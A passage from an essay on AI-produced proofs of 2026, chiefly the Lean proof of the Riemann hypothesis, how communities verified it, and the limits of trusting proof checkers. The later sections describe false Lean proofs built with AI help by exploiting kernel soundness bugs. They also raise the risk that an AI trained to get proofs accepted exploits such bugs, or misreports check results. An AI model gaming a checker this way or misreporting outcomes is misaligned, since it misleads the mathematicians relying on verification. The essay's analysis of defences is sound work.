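In any group, everything on the left except *u* cancels, so the equation holds. The hard part is showing that any operations satisfying it form a group. The program's proof is only about thirty lines long, but Venkatesh prints the first three and challenges readers to work out how to get from each line to the next. Splitting the steps into smaller ones that people can follow would make the proof unmanageably long.

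Bessis expects formal mathematics to divide into Mathlib, which people can understand, and "Mathslop", theorems known to be correct through proofs that nobody has ever understood. He allows that Mathslop may have considerable value, but thinks its proofs add nothing to the shared body of mathematics. To illustrate the danger, he imagined an AI company producing a 2,000,000-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The actual proof was almost nine times as long, but its later compact edition was about 154 times shorter, so a proof's first form may be a poor guide to how readable it can become.

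To keep such proofs accessible, Yu and Jia propose that every proof should have a version for each checker, whether a person or a program. The checker must accept that version and have the resources to check it, and the version must be close enough in meaning to the original by the checker's own standard. For the 200-terabyte Pythagorean triples proof, a checker might verify one fragment and receive cryptographic fingerprints in place of the rest. A person might instead read a summary of the main contradiction and leave billions of small steps to machines.

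A fingerprint can show that nobody has altered the missing part, but not that it is correct, so some machine still has to check the whole proof. The rule also depends on measuring how far a summary departs from the original in meaning, and Yu and Jia acknowledge there is no standard way to do this. If the tolerance is too generous, a nearly empty summary will pass. They also concede that some proofs may have no version that is both faithful and within human limits. Mathematics would then split, they say, into a part humans can understand and a part they cannot.

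The Riemann proof is an early test of this question. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within two days, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein had used three AI systems to help write a 265-page draft guide. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and some other estimates, then reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A reader can therefore follow part of the argument but has to rely on the Lean code for the rest.

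Mathematicians need more than good summaries. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes how people find a proof, verify it, write it up clearly, absorb it into their own work, and finally make it part of the standard theory that students learn. Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can complete the later stages. Human authors also leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers use these signs to see where to slow down. Better AI writing could remove them and make the hardest step look routine.

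It is also unclear who will do this work. Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that proofs used to be a proxy for understanding but no longer are. He wants universities to credit new, well-motivated explanations the way they have traditionally credited proofs of open problems.

### When correctness is enough

Some people expect human understanding to catch up with AI proofs. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* reports that the mathematician Scott Armstrong expects human understanding of a new AI proof about fluid equations to take some weeks, coming after the proof instead of before it. For the Riemann hypothesis, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, according to Torres. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), agrees that the true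 value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of proof and understanding have always changed. If interpreting an AI system's proof takes many mathematicians, he does not see that as necessarily a flaw.

For many uses of a theorem, nobody needs to understand the proof. Alpöge's code also proves a generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of functions that describe, for example, how many primes are one more than a multiple of four. Eric Bach showed in 1990 that if this hypothesis is true, every composite number *n* fails the Miller–Rabin test for some base below 2(ln *n*)², where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 617-digit number, that means trying about four million bases. A number that passes for all of them is certainly prime, and the method involves no random choices.

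The test that Tanswell and Berg used as an example of something less than a proof can therefore now prove that a number is prime. Other methods could already do this without the hypothesis, but the example shows that a theorem can be useful even when a certificate is all we have. A programmer who runs the test needs to know only that the hypothesis is true, but number theorists who hope to extend the argument to other functions need to know how the proof works, and will get much more from a finished version of Rubinstein's guide.

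## What happened when mathematicians were handed machine proofs

Since the 1970s, mathematicians have had to decide what to do with proofs they cannot read. In the older cases, more than fifteen years passed before a proof assistant verified a complete derivation. In 2026, AI systems proved several famous results within a few months, and the proofs ranged from a readable argument to an archive containing only code.

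### Three cases from before AI

Appel and Haken announced their proof of the four colour theorem in 1976, after about 1,200 hours of computer time. Mathematicians had reason to be careful with it, because Alfred Kempe had published a proof in 1879 and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the mistake. In 1981 a student, Ulrich Schmidt, checked about 40% of the part that Appel and Haken had done by hand and found an error, which they later repaired. Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to check the whole proof in the 1990s, gave up, and found a simpler one with 633 configurations, which still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq. It covers both the written argument and the case checking, so nobody has to trust a separate program for the cases.

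The Kepler conjecture states that no way of packing equal balls fills a larger share of space than a greengrocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson finished a proof in 1998 that combined about 250 pages of text with three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but that they could not certify all the computer calculations and had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005. Hales had already started a project to produce a formal proof, which a team of more than twenty people completed in August 2014.

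The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups is mainly the work of people, but no single person has mastered all of it. Daniel Gorenstein declared it complete in the early 1980s, although specialists had not finished the case of the quasithin groups. Mathematicians relied on the theorem for about twenty years before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith confirmed it in 2004 by filling this large gap with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

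By November 2026 the AI company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. On Xena, Buzzard pointed out that the theorem's statement relies on definitions that fill about 5,600 lines of code, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no regular family. He had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's system could prove the theorem. A mistake in one of them would probably leave a real group off the list and make the statement false.

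### Two AI proofs that people could read

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitable square grid, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every positive ε the number stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed positive ε, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs.

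Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). On the day of the announcement, Noga Alon and colleagues published a version that people had checked and digested, so other mathematicians did not have to work from the machine's text.

In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), which builds on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Standard methods take about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and computer scientists had long worked on the assumption that no method could lower the exponent. They had assumed the same about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places in a network, where the standard exponent is 3. The new algorithms lower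 the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

With a billion numbers, the 3SUM saving is less than 2%, even if the new method has no overheads. Nobody could realistically have confirmed the result by timing a program, so acceptance depends on the proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the model's argument and strengthened its result. That is better evidence that they understood the argument than following each line would be, because they had to see which parts could change.

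### The Riemann hypothesis arrives as code

The zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, which mathematicians extend to every complex number *s* except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis states that every other zero has real part 1/2, which implies the best possible bound on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

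Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026 in a four-page note. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the accompanying Lean archive, which has 175,187 files containing around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The note covers the mathematics only in fragments. It traces the argument to a method of Sergei Stepanov, who proved an analogue of the hypothesis for curves using polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing. Alpöge credited Claude with the decisive idea for imitating it, a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and acknowledged not yet having mastered large parts of the argument.

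The release came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and Alpöge said the cynical reading of that timing was false. Who is right hardly matters to the proof's correctness, because the result of a kernel's check does not depend on the motives of whoever supplied the code.

Alpöge's note also mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, too unreadable to post, but on 23 November Alpöge said that the page count had been a joke. News outlets had repeated the figure widely, and Maier reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom was more surprised by the length than by the claim itself.

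Accounts of the joke about a 250,000-page proof differ. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. In Taiwan's Liberty Times, *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (自由時報, 2026) reports Alpöge as saying that the pages were not invented, but that nobody should treat such padded text as a proper proof. The text's first theorem explained how real numbers compare in size. According to *« C’était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026), Alpöge also conceded that the Lean code was full of garbage, but did not withdraw the proof. Neither page count is therefore a useful guide to how long a well-written proof would have to be.

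### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by AI. Torres summarises them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it before anyone had a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, reproduces the statement, which is only a few lines of code, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). In words, if zeta is zero at the complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The number 1 must be excluded explicitly because a function in Lean must have a value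 everywhere, even at 1, where zeta is undefined in ordinary mathematics.

A reader still has to trust Mathlib's definition of zeta, but Maier describes a result that partly removes this need. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formal proof that the Riemann hypothesis implies Robin's inequality. This is the claim that for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the divisors of *n* add up to less than about 1.781 × *n* × ln(ln *n*). The inequality fails at 5,040, where the divisors add up to 19,344 and the bound is about 19,237. A sceptic can read Robin's inequality without knowing anything about complex numbers.

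Compiling the code needed a powerful machine and a lot of patience. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, gives a build time of 21 hours on a high-end rented server. Sutherland finished a build on the day of the announcement and then ran a series of further checks. Some of them used an export of the proof, a 62-gigabyte file that contains the derivation as inert data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. By 22:05 UTC that evening, the results were as follows:

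| Time on 20 November (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Lean's kernel rechecks every file | All accepted |
| 19:05 | nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, checks the export | Accepted after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | con-leche, another independent checker, checks the export | Accepted after just over 3 minutes |
| 21:19 | con-leche compares the theorems with the intended statements | All five match |
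| About 21:55 | lean4lean, a further checker, rechecks every file | All accepted, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| Unfinished at 22:05 | Lean's own kernels check the export; the Comparator tool runs from start to finish | No verdict yet |

Sutherland also confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that the Mathlib files in the build matched the official ones byte for byte. The file comparison would have exposed any change Alpöge or Claude had made to a Mathlib definition.

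To check whether the code proved the intended theorem, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. The Lean community blog reports that two independent tools then matched this statement against the theorem in Alpöge's code. People relied on several checkers written in different programming languages to guard against a kernel bug, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs of their reliability.

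Two older checkers did not process the export because they did not support one of its constructions. Neither found an error in the proof, and a newer version of one of them accepted it.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a Claude model helped both to produce the proof and to test it. An AI system that runs a check could misreport the outcome, which would be a serious weakness if one web page were the only evidence. But Sutherland published the logs, the exported file, and commands for repeating the checks on a machine with about 100 gigabytes of memory, and dozens of other people compiled the code.

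### Certified within a day

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis at 13:55 UTC on 21 November, but not the four other theorems that Sutherland's checks had covered, which included the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually take months to check an important proof.

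Some of the checks had not finished by then. The communities' statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Maier writes that on the morning of 22 November, Lean's kernels had not finished checking the full export in the public runs, and neither had the Comparator run that Buzzard was waiting for, though someone else's run may have finished sooner. This mattered much less after 26 November, when Comparator's strictest mode finished checking a shorter version of the proof with identical theorem statements. Rubinstein reports that all six kernels accepted it.

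A second claimed proof appeared on 20 November and went through a more traditional process. Torres recounts that the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted, a year earlier than planned, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models.

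An expert had spent months on a text written for human readers without reaching a public verdict, while there was a verdict on the unreadable proof in a day. This is because a proof checker can process every line of a formal proof, however obscure, but a person has to judge whether each gap in a prose proof is harmless.

### What people have explained since

Mathematicians did not treat the certificate as an explanation. Tao wrote that the argument appeared to use the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which connects number theory with the study of symmetry. He expected mathematicians to need some time to digest the proof, but thought it would help that they could ask a human author about it. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Aaronson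 considered a Lean certificate the strongest check available, but added that "mathematicians of course won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean".

An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), soon mapped the argument in outline. Leaving out many details, it goes like this:

1. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros of zeta come in pairs that mirror each other across the line with real part 1/2. It is therefore enough to rule out zeros to the right of that line.
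2. A zero to the right would force certain running totals over the primes to rise well above √*x* at some large values of *x*.
3. The proof constructs totals of this kind that stay below a ceiling only slightly higher than √*x*, everywhere between *Y* and *Y*^(3/2), for values of *Y* as large as one likes.
4. These two facts contradict each other, so there is no such zero.

The second step uses fairly standard analysis, and two kernels separately checked that the hypothesis follows if the ceiling exists. Establishing the ceiling is the hard part, and it requires the theta lifts and much other modern number theory.

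This division helps explain why the code is so long. Jay reports that volunteers found the final argument accounted for only 6.6% of the original proof. The rest built the tools for it, many of which were established theories that Mathlib lacked. There is therefore much less new mathematics to understand than the length of 17 million lines suggests.

Volunteers first tried to shrink the proof by automatically deleting everything the final theorems did not use. This removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a complete rewrite, made with colleagues and Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, or 112,827 including comments and blank lines, which is the figure Fukui reports. An ordinary computer can build it in one to two hours.

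Sernau's team also released a documented edition for readers. At about 300,000 lines of code, it is roughly four times as long as the compact edition, so the shortest version of a proof is not necessarily the easiest to follow.

Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming it has the same ratio of code to prose as the 250,000-page version. Replacing 250,000 with Landymore's figure of 60,000 pages gives about 310.

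Rubinstein's draft guide was an early attempt to write the argument in ordinary mathematical language, and others have followed. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that draws on Alpöge's proof, Sernau's rewrite and Rubinstein's guide. Like the guide, it leaves the main difficulty unresolved, and Holtz states that the paper does not derive the arithmetic estimate it needs.

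A more ambitious 43-page text sets out to present the proof in conventional mathematical language. Lausson (2026), in *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages*, reports that a Google employee wrote it with the company's Gemini model and posted it online. As of 30 November, no mathematician had reviewed it. Fluent AI prose can hide a gap that a kernel would catch, so the certificate for the Lean code does not automatically extend to this text.

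Many mathematicians want the proof explained. On 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler and plans a proper written version, but some theorems from Alpöge's student days took nearly ten years to write up, 自由時報 reports.

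The same article gives a formal reason to write up the proof. Verification by the kernels meets neither of the Clay Mathematics Institute's conditions for its million-dollar prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis: the solution must have been in a qualifying publication for at least two years, and mathematicians must generally accept it.

OpenAI released its next major result in a different form, as six papers dated 4 December that describe how an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers construct "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that a Lean proof accompanies the main result. Mathematicians therefore have both a text to study and code to check from the start, but they have had almost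 no time to digest the text.

### The cases on the different readings of "human-provable"

All these theorems are human-provable in principle, provided that people accept the axioms behind them. For the Riemann hypothesis, those are Lean's three standard axioms. The cases differ much more when "human" means real people:

| Result | One unaided person | A community of unaided people | People with a proof checker |
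|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | No, with the known proofs | Possible on paper, but very prone to error | Yes, since 2005 |
| Kepler conjecture | No, with the known proofs | Twelve referees tried and stopped short | Yes, since 2014 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | No | Yes, if specialists can repair the remaining errors | Yes, since 2026, if the definitions are right |
| Unit distance disproof | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
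| 3SUM and shortest paths | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not yet | Not yet | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Exotic four-dimensional spheres | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Yes, since December 2026 |

The entries for unaided people can change when someone finds a better proof. The entry for the four colour theorem has not changed in fifty years. The number of configurations has fallen by about two-thirds, but the proof is still difficult because it has hundreds of separate cases, and no one has found an idea that makes them unnecessary. The Riemann hypothesis looks more promising because people can describe the structure of its proof, and most of the original code turned out not to be needed.

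None of these cases is an example of the interactive reading. Rubinstein did use AI systems to help explain the Riemann proof, but this was ordinary assistance. No theorem limits how often such a system could give a wrong explanation that sounds right, whereas one does limit how often a prover in the sum-check protocol can get a false claim accepted.

The cases also differ in who made the proof readable. Expert mathematicians did this for the unit distance and 3SUM results, before or at publication. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers failed to shrink the code by deleting parts of it, but the developer of the model that helped write it succeeded by using that model again. If this pattern continues, people's ability to read machine proofs will depend partly on how well machines can rewrite them.

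### Why famous results are a poor sample

The Riemann hypothesis had advantages that few theorems share. Experts had agreed on its formal statement in advance. Within hours of the release, mathematicians were checking the proof on large servers, and some developers had updated their checkers in time to handle it. By contrast, Buzzard wrote in November that nobody had yet systematically run the same tests on many of the Lean proofs among the hundreds of papers OpenAI had released in October. The tools are public, but a proof gets tested only if someone cares enough about the result to run them.

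Yates suggests that if AI can generate huge numbers of proofs, producing mathematics may stop being a significant bottleneck. In that case each proof will get less attention, and the treatment of the most famous problem in mathematics will tell us little about what happens to an ordinary lemma. Checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture exhausted the referees, even with twelve of them and the support of a leading journal.

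Case reports cannot give an error rate either, because people write histories of the proofs that survived, and most wrong ones disappear with little notice. Maier points out that claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. One success shows that a community can establish a theorem without reading its proof, but to learn how often people would accept a false proof, researchers would need a sample of ordinary proofs in which they already knew where the errors were.

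## From "the checker accepted it" to "it is true"

People who rely on a proof assistant reason from "Lean accepted a proof of *p*" to "*p* is true". They assume that Lean's logic does not prove falsehoods and that the computer really did check a derivation in that logic. Theorems of logic limit how anyone can justify the first assumption. The second depends on software and hardware, and in 2026 people learned a lot about how the software can fail.

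### Löb's theorem

Suppose someone accepts only what a consistent formal system S can prove, where S includes basic arithmetic. A program has accepted a proof of *p* in S, and this person wants to conclude that *p* is true without reading the proof. They need the principle "if S proves *p*, then *p*". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that S can prove this principle for a given *p* only if S proves *p*.

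The second incompleteness theorem gives a short proof of this:

1. Suppose S proves "if S proves *p*, then *p*", but does not prove *p*.
2. Add "not *p*" to S as an axiom and call the result S′. Since S does not prove *p*, S′ is consistent.
3. S′ proves "not *p*" and also the principle in step 1, so it proves that S does not prove *p*.
4. If S does not prove *p*, adding "not *p*" to it cannot produce a contradiction. S′ can formalise this reasoning, so S′ proves that S′ is consistent.
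5. No consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Now let *p* be "0 = 1". If S could prove that all its theorems are true, it could prove "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1. A person confined to S therefore cannot prove that a checker for S is always right, even if the program has no bugs.

A stronger system can sometimes prove that every theorem of S is true. Second-order arithmetic does this for PA, for example, but anyone who relies on that proof needs a reason to trust second-order arithmetic. Trust in S must eventually come from outside S, usually from whatever convinced people that its axioms are true.

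### A derivation that anyone can rerun

Löb's theorem applies when we know only that *some* proof of *p* exists. It poses no obstacle for a particular derivation *d*, because S always proves "if *d* is a proof of *p*, then *p*". If *d* is a proof of *p*, then S proves *p*, and the conditional follows. If it isn't, S proves that by a finite calculation, and the conditional follows because its first half is false. Someone who works through *d* line by line therefore doesn't need the general claim that S is sound. They only have to accept each axiom and step in *d*.

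Nobody will do this for 17 million lines. Someone who relies on Lean has a machine's report that it checked *d*, and must trust that the machine ran correctly. That belief is about a physical object, so no theorem of S can establish it. But because *d* is a finished file, other people can check it with different programs on different machines, and each run that agrees makes it less likely that a malfunction produced the result.

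### How much Lean's logic assumes

In 1901 Bertrand Russell noticed that the set of all sets that do not contain themselves would contain itself if and only if it did not. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) describes two ways to avoid this paradox. Set theory restricts which sets exist. Type theory, on which Lean is based, gives every expression a type and treats Russell's set as a grammatical error. Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to translate between the two approaches. To translate type theory into set theory, Werner added inaccessible cardinals to the standard axioms of set theory. These are infinities so large that the sets below any one of them form a universe in which all the standard axioms hold.

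*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that Lean's logic and standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. People who accept those axioms therefore have no further reason to doubt what Lean's logic proves about numbers.

Lean's axioms are strong, though. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that a small part of Lean's logic, without the axiom of choice, proves the consistency of ZF (standard set theory without choice). Anyone who trusts everything Lean can prove is therefore assuming more than ZF, although a particular proof may use much less. To accept a proof of a Π₁ sentence, such as the one equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a sceptic about inaccessible cardinals only has to believe that the axioms are consistent.

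### A kernel small enough to read

The de Bruijn criterion calls for a proof assistant whose proofs a small, simple program can check. It is named after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began building Automath, one of the first proof-checking systems, in the late 1960s. In Lean, the checking program is called the kernel. A statement is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type, so the kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with the one claimed. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said in The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean* that a fast kernel takes about 5,000 lines of code and that a kernel should be something users could write themselves. At one line a minute, a person could read 5,000 lines in about two working weeks.

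In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), the computer scientist Robert Pollack asked what a sceptic should do when handed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, almost thirty years before one existed. He separated two questions, whether the file is a derivation and what the derived statement means. Sceptics can answer the first by running the file through a simple checker that they have examined or written themselves. To answer the second, they have to read the statement and its definitions. Believing the theorem then takes the same kind of understanding as believing a proof in a journal, except that, as Pollack conceded, the reader also relies on empirical knowledge about computers.

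Some proof assistants do not have to store a theorem's derivation, because their programming language ensures that only the kernel's functions can create a theorem. Robin Milner introduced this design in the 1970s, and Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, defends it in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Not storing derivations saves a lot of memory, but a sceptic has no finished file to run through another checker. Paulson doubts that this is much of a loss, and he has a good example in the events of July 2026.

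### The false disproof of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody had settled the conjecture in nearly a century when, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" made with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a copy of the independent checker nanoda.

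The disproof proved nothing, because it relied on a soundness bug, a fault that lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel omitted a check on part of certain definitions. This was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

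nanoda did make the missing check, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developers had since fixed. The false proof needed both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

Two days after the fix, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing derivations to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first breaks down, only to find that the spare doesn't work either.

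Evidence against this view came in September. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more soundness bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent built two false proofs from one of these bugs, and nanoda caught both. Here are the soundness bugs with the evidence on how well other checks worked:

| Fix released in 2026 | Who found the bug | Did other checks protect users? |
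|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, if they used the recommended method for untrusted proofs |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI help | Only if their copy of nanoda was up to date |
| 14 September | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Yes, nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| 14 September | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's models | nanoda did not, but lean4lean probably did |
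| 14 September | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Yes, if the other checker did not use Lean's runtime |

Lean's runtime is the support code that manages memory and large numbers while a Lean program runs. nanoda is written in Rust and does not use that runtime.

Independent checking therefore works some of the time. There are too few recorded cases to estimate a rate, and all of them come from people who were looking for weaknesses.

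### More bugs, or more people looking?

Until 2026, Lean's soundness record looked excellent. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that nobody had found a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, in its entire release history. But Lean 4 was a complete rewrite, and the external checkers for Lean 3 no longer worked with it. An earlier proof that Lean's logic is sound no longer applied directly either, because some features had changed. Carneiro concluded that because everyone makes mistakes, developers need a process that catches them.

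*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's checkers and other proof assistants, as AI models got very good at finding them. AI made searching for bugs much easier, so the spike doesn't mean that the kernels got worse. Fewer bugs were found earlier probably partly because people had searched so little.

According to the release notes, all three September bugs required deliberately constructed input, so ordinary proofs are unlikely to trigger such a bug. The danger is greater with an AI system trained to get proofs accepted, because exploiting a bug might be easier than finding a real proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked.

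Even when a false proof passes the kernel, someone may notice the cheating. According to the LessWrong post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed Kumar's disproof could see that it was cheating, and so could Claude. The post sets out a wager on whether, within a year, a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems.

### Thirty-six checkers

Lean's developers responded partly by encouraging people to write more checkers. By early December the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that tests them, listed 36, including some written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. Its tests include 97 invalid proofs, and it ranks checkers first by how many of these they wrongly accept. Since October, Lean has also included a command that exports a proof and runs it through several kernels. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura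 (2026) asks users to report any disagreement.

Checkers can share bugs, so agreement among 36 of them is weaker evidence than 36 independent checks would be. Carneiro's lean4lean, for example, had the July bug too, because it copied that part of the official kernel's design. Unrelated bugs can also be combined, as they were in Kumar's disproof, so we can't simply multiply failure rates. If two kernels each wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their failures were independent, both would accept only one in a million, but someone could deliberately search for such a proof.

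Size is also becoming a problem. De Moura mentions a Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and warns that the current approach to external checking will not scale that far. If only a few organisations can rerun a proof, everyone else has to trust their report that it passed.

### A checker with its own proof

A formal proof about a checker can cover every possible input, whereas passing 97 tests does not show that the checker would pass a 98th. Breitner's con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean to come with such a proof. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

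The proof builds on a model by Carneiro that interprets Lean's logic in set theory. In outline, the idea is:

1. Interpret each type as a set and each expression of that type as a member of the set. A true statement becomes a set with one member, and a false statement becomes the empty set.
2. Show that whenever the checker accepts an expression as having a certain type, the expression's interpretation really does belong to the corresponding set.
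3. A proof of a statement is an expression of that type. If the checker accepts one, the statement's set has a member, so the statement is true in the model.
4. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, so the checker can never accept a proof of one.

Breitner first tried a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. This would have certified one proof at a time, and it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical. The correctness proof for con-leche covers all inputs at once, so the checker doesn't have to justify its steps as it runs. De Moura reports that it checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

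The correctness proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Even a verified checker needs some assumption like this from outside the system. Suppose Lean could prove, without such an assumption, that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. If con-leche accepts everything that Lean's logic proves, Lean would then have proved its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out unless Lean is inconsistent.

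The assurance is also somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof. A bug in that kernel could in principle have caused it to accept a faulty proof. People can reduce this risk by checking the correctness proof with other kernels, as with any other Lean proof.

Verification can find mistakes that testing has missed. Carneiro is also trying to verify lean4lean, and in August that work had not yet reached the part with the July bug. De Moura thinks verifying that part would have exposed the bug, because the proof could not have succeeded.

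### What still has to work

con-leche's proof is about its source code. To run it, people need a compiler, Lean's runtime and a computer, and the proof covers none of them. An experiment described in *who watches the watchers* shows how this can matter. A Claude agent spent a weekend attacking a data-compression program written in Lean, which came with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. In over 105 million test runs, it found no memory faults in the verified code. But it did find one in Lean's runtime, which affected every version of Lean up to then. Arithmetic libraries can fail too. The September release of Lean stopped supporting older versions of GMP, a widely used library for large numbers, because their bugs could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

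To guard against such faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The translation, con-ron, comes with a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm. Rust has a different compiler and runtime, so a fault in Lean's runtime is very unlikely to affect con-ron in the same way. The proof uses a tool called Aeneas to represent Rust code in Lean, so it also depends on that representation being correct.

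Hardware can also go wrong. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered, while doing a calculation with primes, that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. Rerunning a calculation on the same kind of chip would not reveal such a design fault, but running it on a different kind would. Random faults are less worrying, because for a bad proof to keep passing, a fault would have to turn a rejection into an acceptance and then happen again on other people's machines.

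### Compared with human referees

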